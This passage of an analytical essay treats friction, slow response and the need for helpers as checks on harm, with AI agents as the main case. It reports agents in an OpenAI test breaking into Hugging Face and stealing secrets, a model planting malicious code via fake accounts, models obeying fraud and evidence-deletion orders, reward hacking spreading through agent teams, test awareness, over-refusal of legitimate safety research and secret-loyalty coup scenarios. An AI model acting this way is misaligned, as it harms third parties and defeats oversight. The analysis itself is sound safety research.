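Hugging Face, the victim, shut the agents out about two and a half days after they first obtained its data. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took eight and a half days to begin stopping the test. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

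The agents were not especially fast. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. If a skilled person can manage 20 such actions an hour, about eight people working at any one time could have kept up, although one person working eight hours a day would have needed 110 days. The agents sometimes worked faster than the average, and they did not need sleep or weekends. Still, the long response time did more harm here than the agents' speed, because at 163 actions an hour, human defenders could have greatly limited the damage by responding within an hour or two.

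The attack also grew while nobody was stopping it. METR found that of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. When the rate rises during an attack, a quick response prevents more damage than the simple formula suggests. If the rate starts at zero and grows steadily, damage increases with the square of the response time, so halving the response time cuts the damage to a quarter.

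The two companies noticed different things. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a pattern among them revealed the break-in. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside its own network, and staff found the Hugging Face break-in only after investigating for a day.

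In late May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The alert of 27 June led staff to agents that were using a shared service to communicate and to reach other machines, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The people who handled the outage in July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. As at Knight, someone received a warning and the organisation failed to act on it. Faster detection would not have helped much unless the people on call had also judged the signs differently.

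Even after the alert of 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed before staff began to stop the test. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of the attack and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. This friction, meant for attackers, delayed the investigation during an emergency until Hugging Face switched to an openly available model that it could run itself.

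METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI services to study some 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their findings on how the agents in the transcripts behaved are independent, but they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI is the only source for its account of its own alerts and response, although much of that account is unflattering.

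Hugging Face could reverse much of the damage. It replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. A backup can restore deleted files, as it did for Lemkin, but it can't remove copies of leaked files that other people may have kept.

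Excess permissions explain less here than in the Replit and inbox cases. The agents needed to download software packages from a shared service. METR found that the minimal access this required let them leave messages there for each other, because the service does not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Stricter separation between the agents would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not impossible, since the agents also found several previously unknown flaws. An organisation can't count on having closed every such gap, so it still needs to be able to stop agents quickly.

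OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. It now aims to have its monitoring system notify them within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it tuned that monitoring with hindsight.

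At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 163 actions in the hour the new rule allows. An agent deleting 10,000 records a minute would destroy 600,000 in the same hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

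## The need for other people's help

Slowness gives outsiders time to step in. When an act needs several people, each participant also has some power to prevent it. The FBI needed about 17 agents to follow one car day and night. The agents were expensive, and each of them knew whom they were following and could have refused to take part.

Suppose a company director wants to hide a loss by backdating invoices and needs her bookkeeper to do it. He can refuse. He can object, and hearing someone call it fraud may make her reconsider. He can delay by asking for the order in writing. Even if he complies, he can tell a journalist or testify years later. An AI agent can now do the same afternoon's work without refusing, objecting, delaying or exposing her afterward.

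A reluctant bookkeeper raises *c* in the condition for going ahead, *b* > *c* + *ps*, because the director has to persuade or pay him. He also raises *p*, because he may tell someone. Replacing him with an agent can therefore lower both. An agent's logs might serve as evidence in place of his testimony, but the director may be able to delete them.

### How many people have to agree

Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each refuses with probability *r*, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

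1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs 50 people has a 92% chance of meeting at least one refusal. If agents take over most of the work and the plan needs only three people, that chance falls to 14%. Leaks also become less likely with fewer people. If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 92% for a group of 50 and 14% for a group of three.

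People's choices are seldom independent, and those of copies of one AI model are probably much less so. Suppose that with probability *ρ* the whole group makes a single shared decision, and that otherwise each member decides alone. The chance of at least one refusal is then

*ρr* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*),

and *ρ* is also the correlation between any two members' choices. With *r* at 5%, the results are:

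| Helpers | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 49% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% | 5% |

A hundred copies that always choose alike provide no more protection than one. But if they refuse, the organiser loses the whole workforce at once. When one person out of 50 refuses, the organiser can often manage with the other 49. If the plan fails only when at least five of the 50 refuse, helpers who decide independently and each refuse 5% of the time will stop it about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for identical copies with the same refusal rate. If they each refuse 20% of the time, they will stop it 98% of the time, compared with 20% for the copies.

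Organisers can also repeat a request to a model more safely than to a person. Suppose a model obeys a certain order one time in 20, and each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. An organiser who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one session to obey. A bookkeeper would remember the earlier requests and might tell somebody about them.

### The "many hands"

The most serious use of this argument concerns people who try to seize power. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that such people have historically needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work.

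Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate attempts to seize power have required. Claude should refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society is on a short list of things Claude must never do. For less flagrant cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account.

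The request covers only refusal. The absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions, so it need not try to stop a coup that somebody else is carrying out. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, so if Claude refuses, it should not resist when properly authorised people stop or correct it. A developer can retrain a model faster than anyone can retrain a soldier, so Claude's refusal of an order from Anthropic would last only as long as Anthropic's leaders allowed, unless employees refused to do the retraining.

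Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with influence over a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but works for that person when it matters. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems could have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that no one else could match.

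A plotter could exploit the correlation between copies of a model by giving it a secret loyalty. If the army, the police and the tax office all used the same model, one act of tampering could affect all three. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems to assist coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest capabilities. With these measures, a plotter would again need other people's cooperation, because corrupting the model would also require corrupting the auditors or the other parties with access.

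The argument is much stronger for the future than for the present. A coup usually needs people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents, and software can't do that without robots. But agents can already do much of the paperwork, such as reading intercepted messages or drawing up lists of opponents. If officials' refusals mattered more than soldiers' in some past attempts, the need for other people's help may become a weaker check well before robots can replace soldiers.

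### People who obeyed

Ordinary people have often carried out terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men they had to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at once. Others dropped out during the shooting, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men went on to give what they thought was the strongest electric shock.

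At Józefów at least one man was almost certain to refuse, and some did, but the commander could do without them. The formula for the chance of at least one refusal therefore overstates how much the need for helpers protects people when those helpers are easy to replace. The formula is more realistic for plans that depend on a few specialists or that fail if word gets out.

People have sometimes stopped a plan by refusing to take part. When hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. The plotters could not easily replace those men in the time they had. An organiser who expects even a few refusals also has to attempt less or tell fewer people about the plan. If he abandons it for that reason, there is rarely any record.

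These cases show that people do not reliably refuse, and that losing human refusal would remove less protection than the table suggests. They do not show that AI agents would be more reliable. Comparing the two requires giving people and AI agents the same dishonest instructions.

### Dice and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, made that comparison and also examined the person who gives the instructions. In their main task, a participant privately sees a die roll, reports the result, and earns one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who reports ten sixes earns 60.

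One experiment assigned 597 people to four groups. The first group reported their own rolls, and the others told a machine how to report for them:

- With rules, participants wrote down which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose whether the machine would learn from honest reports, from reports that were sometimes too high, or from reports that were always six.
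- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training data and 15% with the dial. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine, and the figures for those who did were very similar.

Reporting ten die rolls takes hardly any work, so saving labour can't explain much of the difference. A person who reports a false six has to tell the lie, and one who writes a rule has to spell it out, but one who turns a dial to "maximize profit" can leave the lie to the machine. Reluctance to lie oneself acts like part of *c*. For most people, it outweighed an average gain of 25 cents when they reported their own rolls, but not when they used the dial.

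The stakes were tiny, and some participants may have assumed that the experimenters were permitting them to use the dial's profit setting. Köbis and colleagues found similar results when they changed the dial's labels, but any such dial would still suggest permission. The experiment is therefore better evidence that vague instructions make dishonesty easier than of how many people would use them to commit serious fraud.

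The agents that most people use take instructions in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues found that about a quarter of such instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. They found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat at dice more than they asked other people to. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human helpers to declare 85% of the earnings and machines to declare 83%, a small but statistically significant difference.

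Human and AI helpers differed far more in how often they obeyed. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary for general readers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people carried out 42% of fully dishonest instructions in the dice task, and the GPT-4 model carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human helpers had a financial reason to obey, so many of those who refused gave up money.

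If 100 people give fully dishonest instructions about dice, human helpers will carry out 42 of them and machines 93. If machines also make delegation ten times as common, the number carried out rises from 42 to 930. Most of this increase comes from more frequent delegation rather than machines' higher compliance rate, so a machine that refused more often would only partly prevent it. However, 74% of participants said after trying both that they would rather do the task themselves in future.

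### Choosing a helper that obeys

Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The first two carried out 98% of the fully dishonest dice instructions, and Llama carried out 79%. A general reminder about honesty reduced compliance somewhat, but the most effective remedy was adding a sentence to the user's message that forbade misreporting the dice. A company could add such a sentence automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty.

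These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests have had more varied results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI models ten times each in a scenario where a company's chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek's v3.2 nine times, and Grok-4 five times. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, as did two Claude models.

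One of those Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had obeyed nearly every instruction to cheat at dice. The scenarios differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the model may refuse serious crimes much more readily than petty lies. If so, the dice results exaggerate the danger of violent or large-scale wrongdoing. They may still be a fair guide to small frauds, which are what most people would be tempted to commit.

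The differences between models create another problem, since an executive who wants to get rid of evidence needs only one that obeys. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people could choose a helper after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest helpers, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Trying ten models in an afternoon is also much less risky than looking for a dishonest bookkeeper, because each candidate a company approaches may tell someone.

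### Harm that nobody ordered

A good helper refuses bad orders and also notices when an ordinary job has begun to hurt someone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

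AISI knows of no resulting harm. The plan needed the maintainer, a stranger, to accept malicious code, but Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the maintainer caught the code and refused it. This attempt was not the model's only lapse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

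AISI (2026) followed this up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated replays of the attack with seven models. The researchers added information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

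Questioning a model is a poor way to find out whether it will refuse, because it may give the right answer in an interview and then not act on it after hours of work on a difficult task. People are also inconsistent, so an employer who hires by interview runs a similar risk. But an organisation that deploys one model in thousands of places repeats the same mistake in all of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four others in between 0.3% and 8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5's written reasons for stopping were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. Friction may therefore explain much of GPT-5.5's good record, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might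 get past those obstacles.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also remarked much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour. AISI could not determine how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have behaved better if it had believed the results it was seeing were real. It stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

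If a model judges an attack correctly when asked about it directly but may still carry it out as an agent, a developer could have a separate copy assess each risky step before the agent takes it. The copy would not have spent hours on the task, but it might share the agent's other faults, and the question would have to include the facts that make the step harmful.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can see what their teammates have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad conduct spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

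Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, Vaid planted one that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These findings make the table's column for identical choices more plausible, even for agents that would behave differently on their own. Suppose ten agents each have a 93% chance of behaving honestly alone. If they work separately, at least one is practically certain to be honest. If each first sees cheating that was accepted, and then has only a 6% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest falls to about 46%. It may be lower still if the agents also influence one another.

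In one experiment, rejecting cheating submissions did not stop them from influencing other agents. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. They may have learned a method that worked from the shared record. A reviewer could avoid this by keeping rejected work out of that record.

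Honest objections spread as well. In one experiment, a teammate's warning that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade cheating reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In another, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and two after a second. But when the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. A bookkeeper who objects at a meeting can influence his colleagues in the same way, and probably has more influence before the first false invoice has gone through.

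Models differed in these tests too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The cheating also faded in some conditions. When the agents in the 256-member networks moved to a second problem, they all followed the rule.

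The task was narrow, and passing a faulty programming test harms nobody directly. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that a large team of agents will include a few reliable dissenters, as a large office might. A developer who wants dissent probably has to design for it, for example by mixing models from different companies or by giving some agents the sole job of raising objections.

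### Refusing too readily

A model that refuses more often will also refuse more honest requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of a serious crime, and a model refuses 99% of those but also 1% of all the others. It will refuse about 1,000 honest requests for every criminal one. That may be justified if the crime would have killed someone, but it clearly isn't if the crime is backdating invoices.

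In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in legitimate safety research. Hugging Face ran into the same problem when it investigated the July break-in.

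Such mistakes are worse when they are correlated. A citizen whom one clerk wrongly turns away can try another, but if every counter uses the same model, she will probably get the same answer everywhere. Anthropic makes a similar point in Claude's constitution, describing Claude's replies as more like "policies" than individual choices because so many people send it similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same request, and it treats refusing too often as a serious problem too.

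A model may also fail to identify which side is legitimate. During a coup, both sides usually claim to be defending the law, and an agent gets most of its information from its user. A plotter could mislead it into treating the elected government as the usurper, or divide the work into 50 harmless-looking tasks and give each to a separate session. People can fall for both tricks, but a soldier can check what he is told by looking outside or calling his family. Refusal by models is therefore a more promising safeguard against plainly wrong orders than against a skilfully disguised plan.

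Another objection is that an unelected developer that decides which orders its models refuse has some power over every government that depends on them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about this. Using models from several companies reduces the power of any one developer, but makes it easier for a wrongdoer to find a model that obeys.

These drawbacks are smaller if the model only refuses, and does not sabotage the work or report its user to the police on a mistaken suspicion. The director whose agent won't backdate invoices can still do it herself or ask the bookkeeper. An honest user whom the model misunderstands can also do the work without it or ask someone else, as long as there is time and somebody still knows how.

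## When friction does more harm than good

One reason to doubt that friction is worth protecting is that doing a job without an AI agent takes time, and some people have far less of it than others. Nobody designed implicit safeguards to target harm, so they hinder everyone who wants to do the same kind of thing, and most of those people mean no harm. They also hinder some people more than others. A trip to a government office may take up part of a salaried worker's afternoon but cost a cleaner with two jobs a day's wages.

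Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the friction that people meet in dealing with governments into three costs. Learning costs are the time people spend finding out that a benefit exists and whether they qualify. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and fees, and psychological costs are the stress and stigma. The economist Richard Thaler coined a related word, "sludge". Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) used it for friction of any size that people face when they want to do something, good or bad. His *Sludge Audits* (2020) narrowed it to "excessive or unjustified frictions". Under the second definition, sludge is always bad, and people will disagree about which forms count as sludge.

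At its worst, administrative burden has led to deaths. Between 1932 and 1938, American law allowed some 26,000 immigrants a year from Germany, but two-thirds of those places went unused. Jews trying to leave had to get police records and certified birth certificates from the government that was persecuting them, and show that they would not need public support in America. The State Department defended this friction as a safeguard. Herd and Moynihan report that it refused to waive the documents because criminals might get in.

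Most paperwork is merely tedious, but there is a lot of it. Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal forms in 2015, which Sunstein values at $195.6 billion, assuming $20 an hour. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) puts the latest total at 11.6 billion hours, worth $232 billion at the same rate. These totals are a poor measure of waste, because about three-quarters of the 2015 hours went on Treasury forms, mostly for tax, and a government can't collect taxes without some information. One popular reform would have the tax office calculate simple returns itself. Herd and Moynihan cite an estimate that this would save 225 million hours, only about 3% of the Treasury's total.

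Unclaimed benefits may be a better guide. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that eligible Americans fail to claim more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because claiming them takes effort. The government keeps that money, but it doesn't reach the people Congress meant it for. Fewer than half of eligible adults are enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023). Friction isn't always to blame for low enrollment. Only about 21% of eligible families receive housing subsidies, mainly because there aren't enough for all of them.

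Some people may also skip a benefit because they don't much want it. *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* (Cholli and Wu, 2026) reports that nearly half of the eligible children who are not on Medicaid already receive help from another programme. Their families have managed at least one application, so they may have found a second too much trouble, or may not have thought Medicaid worth having. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case where only the effort of applying changed.

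### One extra step in Massachusetts

Shepard and Wagner (2025) found a case where friction did more harm than good in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*. Massachusetts offered free health insurance to its poorest residents who had no other coverage. They had to apply, prove they qualified, and then choose among several free plans. Until 2010, the state chose a plan for anyone who did not reply. Then it stopped, and people who did not choose by phone, post or online got no insurance.

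New enrolment immediately fell by 33% when the state stopped choosing plans for people. It did not fall among people with slightly higher incomes, for whom the state had never chosen plans. When the state briefly resumed choosing plans in late 2010, enrolment returned to its old level, then dropped again when the state stopped. Earlier research suggests that raising the price of insurance by about $470 a year would have deterred as many people.

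Choosing a plan can't have taken anything like $470 worth of effort. Shepard and Wagner estimate that a typical spell of cover, about a year, would have been worth $550 to $1,300 to the average person who missed out. Everyone in the study had already applied, so they knew about the programme, and fewer than 4% of enrollees had other insurance. The most likely explanation is that people forgot or did not pay attention.

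People also underestimate how often friction will stop them. In an experiment Sunstein describes, people who could claim money by posting a form thought there was about an 80% chance they would do it, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. When the researchers removed a page that people had to print and sign, 54% sent the form.

### Who gives up

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that an "ordeal", such as a long queue, can direct help to those who need it most, because people who need it less won't bother. A queue may also put off people with well-paid work, whose time is worth more.

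The Massachusetts data support part of this. The people who dropped out were younger and healthier, and Shepard and Wagner estimate that they valued insurance 28% less than those who chose a plan. But their medical spending was 44% lower, so they would have been cheaper to insure. In the main estimate, they would have received more value for each dollar of public money than the people who stayed. They were also poorer, on average, and lived in more disadvantaged areas.

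*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) contradicts the argument more directly. It examines what happened when the US government closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. Suppose that 100 people used to apply and 50 of them qualified. After the closures, 90 would apply and 42 would qualify. Eight people who would have qualified now get nothing, either because they didn't apply or because they applied and failed without help with the form. In both cases, the closures did more to keep out people who were entitled to help than people who were not. The effect was largest for people with little education.

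In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show why the theory can go wrong. Nichols and Zeckhauser assumed that an ordeal takes up time, which is worth most to people who can earn most. If the difficulty lies in understanding a form, it is a greater burden for people who struggle with forms, and the same model predicts that the ordeal will keep out the wrong people.

Kleinman (2026) notes that studies consistently find that hassle reduces take-up but differ on whether it deters the neediest people most. Herd and Moynihan's *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* concludes that the average burden in American social programmes has fallen over 30 years, while the gap between those who face high and low burdens has grown.

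An AI agent is good at the kind of work that Deshpande and Li worry about, such as finding the right form and explaining what it requires. The people whom paperwork now hurts most could therefore benefit most from an agent, provided they have access to a good one and know to ask it.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Reducing effort helped people long before AI. In one experiment that Herd and Moynihan describe, helping families fill in the American student aid form raised college enrolment by 29%. American schools can enrol poor children for free meals automatically, using existing government records. By the 2014–15 school year, automatic enrolment covered more than 11 million children, about 91% of those eligible, according to Sunstein.

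The best recent evidence on AI comes from the courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which a party had no lawyer had long been about 11%, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The rise came in disputes where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures. There was essentially no rise in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

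Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debt has grown, and in 2025 the federal government stopped much of its enforcement work on behalf of people who can't afford a lawyer. The response also questions whether the detector works on legal documents, but this objection seems weaker than the others because the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI writing tools were common. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, which remained after adjustments for earlier trends. AI has probably brought some people to court who would otherwise have stayed away, but nobody has shown how many.

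It is less clear what people without lawyers gained by going to court. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that they now lose 6% less and settle 3% more. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of the cases. Levy told the legal news service MLex that it is still "very, very, very rare" for such a person to win. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* adds that, in some data, courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. Even so, if the number who sue rises by half and the same share settle, the number who get a settlement will also rise by half. These cases also take up more of the courts' time. By mid-2025 they generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI.

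Automation can also make things harder for people when the institution controls it. Indiana hired IBM to automate its benefit applications, which let people apply from home. But the system was rigid and full of errors, and enrolment in food, cash and medical assistance fell sharply, most of all in poorer counties, according to Healthcare Economist's *Why don't more people take up public services* (2025). An applicant's own AI agent might get her past some of the errors in such a system, but she couldn't correct a wrong decision.

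### A test for added friction

Some friction may still be worth adding. Sunstein argues that governments should compare the costs and benefits of each piece of paperwork and ask who bears the costs. For friction that is meant to prevent harm, the comparison is

net value = harm prevented − value of good acts deterred − cost imposed on acts that still happen.

Suppose 10,000 people want to send a request. For 9,000 of them the request is a good act, and for the other 1,000 it is a harmful one that costs other people $20. Someone adds a step that takes each sender $1 worth of time, and it deters 5% of the good acts, or 450. Rational senders give up only if the act is worth less than $1 to them, so assume each lost good act was worth $0.50. The step's net effect then depends on how many harmful acts it deters, and on whether the $1 is wasted time or a fee paid to someone else.

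| | Harm prevented | Good acts lost | Time wasted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 of time, deters 60% of harmful acts | $12,000 | $225 | $8,950 | $2,825 |
| $1 of time, deters 30% of harmful acts | $6,000 | $225 | $9,250 | −$3,475 |
| $1 fee, deters 60% of harmful acts | $12,000 | $225 | $0 | $11,775 |
| $1 fee, deters 30% of harmful acts | $6,000 | $225 | $0 | $5,775 |

When the drawback of a step is the time it takes, the step has to deter about 47% of harmful acts to break even. Nearly all of that time is lost by people who carry on anyway, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Honest scientists who have to prove they wrote their own papers are in the same position. A designer who counts only the harm prevented and the people who gave up will miss the time lost by those who carried on.

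A fee does better because the person who receives the dollar can spend it, while nobody gains from a wasted hour. In the table, collecting the fee costs nothing and a dollar matters equally to everyone. But a fee is hard on people with little money, just as a queue is hard on people with little time. Sunstein points out that the difference between spending time and spending money can vanish when people pay someone else to do the work. If AI agents make that cheap for everyone, a form that used to take an hour will act more like a small fee, except that the money goes to an AI company.

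The least secure figure in the example is the $0.50 value of a lost good act. In Massachusetts, one small step led people to give up something worth hundreds of dollars. If each lost good act is worth more than about $6.80, the time-wasting step causes a net loss even when it deters 60% of harmful acts. The fee remains worthwhile up to about $26.70. A designer therefore needs to know how many people give up and how much they lose.

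Friction also has to fall mainly on harmful acts. Suppose there are nine good acts for every harmful one, and a fee deters the same share of each. The fee does more good than harm only if a harmful act does more than nine times as much damage as a lost good act was worth. Very serious harm can meet that condition, but petty harm usually won't, so for petty harm the friction must deter a much larger share of harmful acts than of good ones. Whether it does depends, as in the threshold model, on how many wrongdoers have only a little to gain.

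The test also works only if people agree on which acts are harmful. Several American states require women to attend counselling and wait before an abortion, and one study that Sunstein cites found that such burdens reduced abortions by 13 to 15%. Some people would count that drop as harm prevented and others as good acts deterred, and the test provides no way to decide who is right.

### When the wrongdoer is richer or more patient

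In the example so far, wrongdoers give up more easily than honest people. Suppose instead that wrongdoers have more money and staff, so the $1 step deters only 5% of harmful acts but 30% of good ones. It then prevents $1,000 of harm but loses $1,350 worth of good acts. If the step takes people's time, another $7,250 is wasted and the net loss is $7,600. If it is a fee, there is still a net loss of $350. Adding more friction would not obviously help, since honest people would keep giving up first.

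Georgetown Law says that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt collection suits, hoping that the people they sue won't respond and that they will win by default. It also cites evidence that companies use AI to file suits in state courts. Some of the debts are real, but a company that wins by default doesn't have to prove that the debt it claims is.

Suppose a company files 10,000 suits and gains $1,000 whenever the defendant fails to answer. If 7,000 people don't answer, it gains $7 million. An extra $50 fee for each suit would cost the company $500,000, which is too little to stop it, but the same fee might stop a tenant from suing to recover a $300 deposit. Now suppose defendants use an AI agent to draft their answers and only 2,000 fail to respond. The company's gain from defaults drops to $2 million, and it has to prove its case against the other 8,000. Removing friction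 reduces harm here because the company profits from defendants' difficulty in responding. In the earlier notation, making it easier to answer lowers *b* for the company.

Companies sometimes keep friction in place for the same reason. According to Herd and Moynihan, Intuit, which sells tax software, spent $13 million on federal lobbying as part of its opposition to letting the tax office calculate simple returns. Sunstein cites an analysis by the British charity Citizens Advice of people stuck with unwanted subscriptions, such as gym memberships. Companies had at first refused nine out of ten of those who tried to cancel. The charity had collected these cases, so they may be worse than usual.

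Being able to wait can give a wrongdoer the same advantage as having money. Suppose the landlord who owes $300 offers the tenant $150 today, knowing the court won't hear her case for six months. He loses nothing by waiting, but she has to pay rent on her new flat this week, so she takes the $150. An AI agent could have written her claim in ten minutes, but she would still have had to wait for the hearing.

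## Asking a person to approve each action

Software can aim friction at harmful acts more precisely than a queue or a long form can. AI agents usually do this with an approval prompt. Before the agent runs a command, deletes a file or sends an email, it shows a person the proposed action and waits for permission.

An approval prompt is meant to restore some of the safeguards people lose when they stop doing the work themselves. However fast an agent is, it does no damage while it waits. The person can reconsider the action and catch mistakes, and she knows what she meant by instructions the agent may have misread. If something goes wrong, somebody saw the action beforehand and agreed to it.

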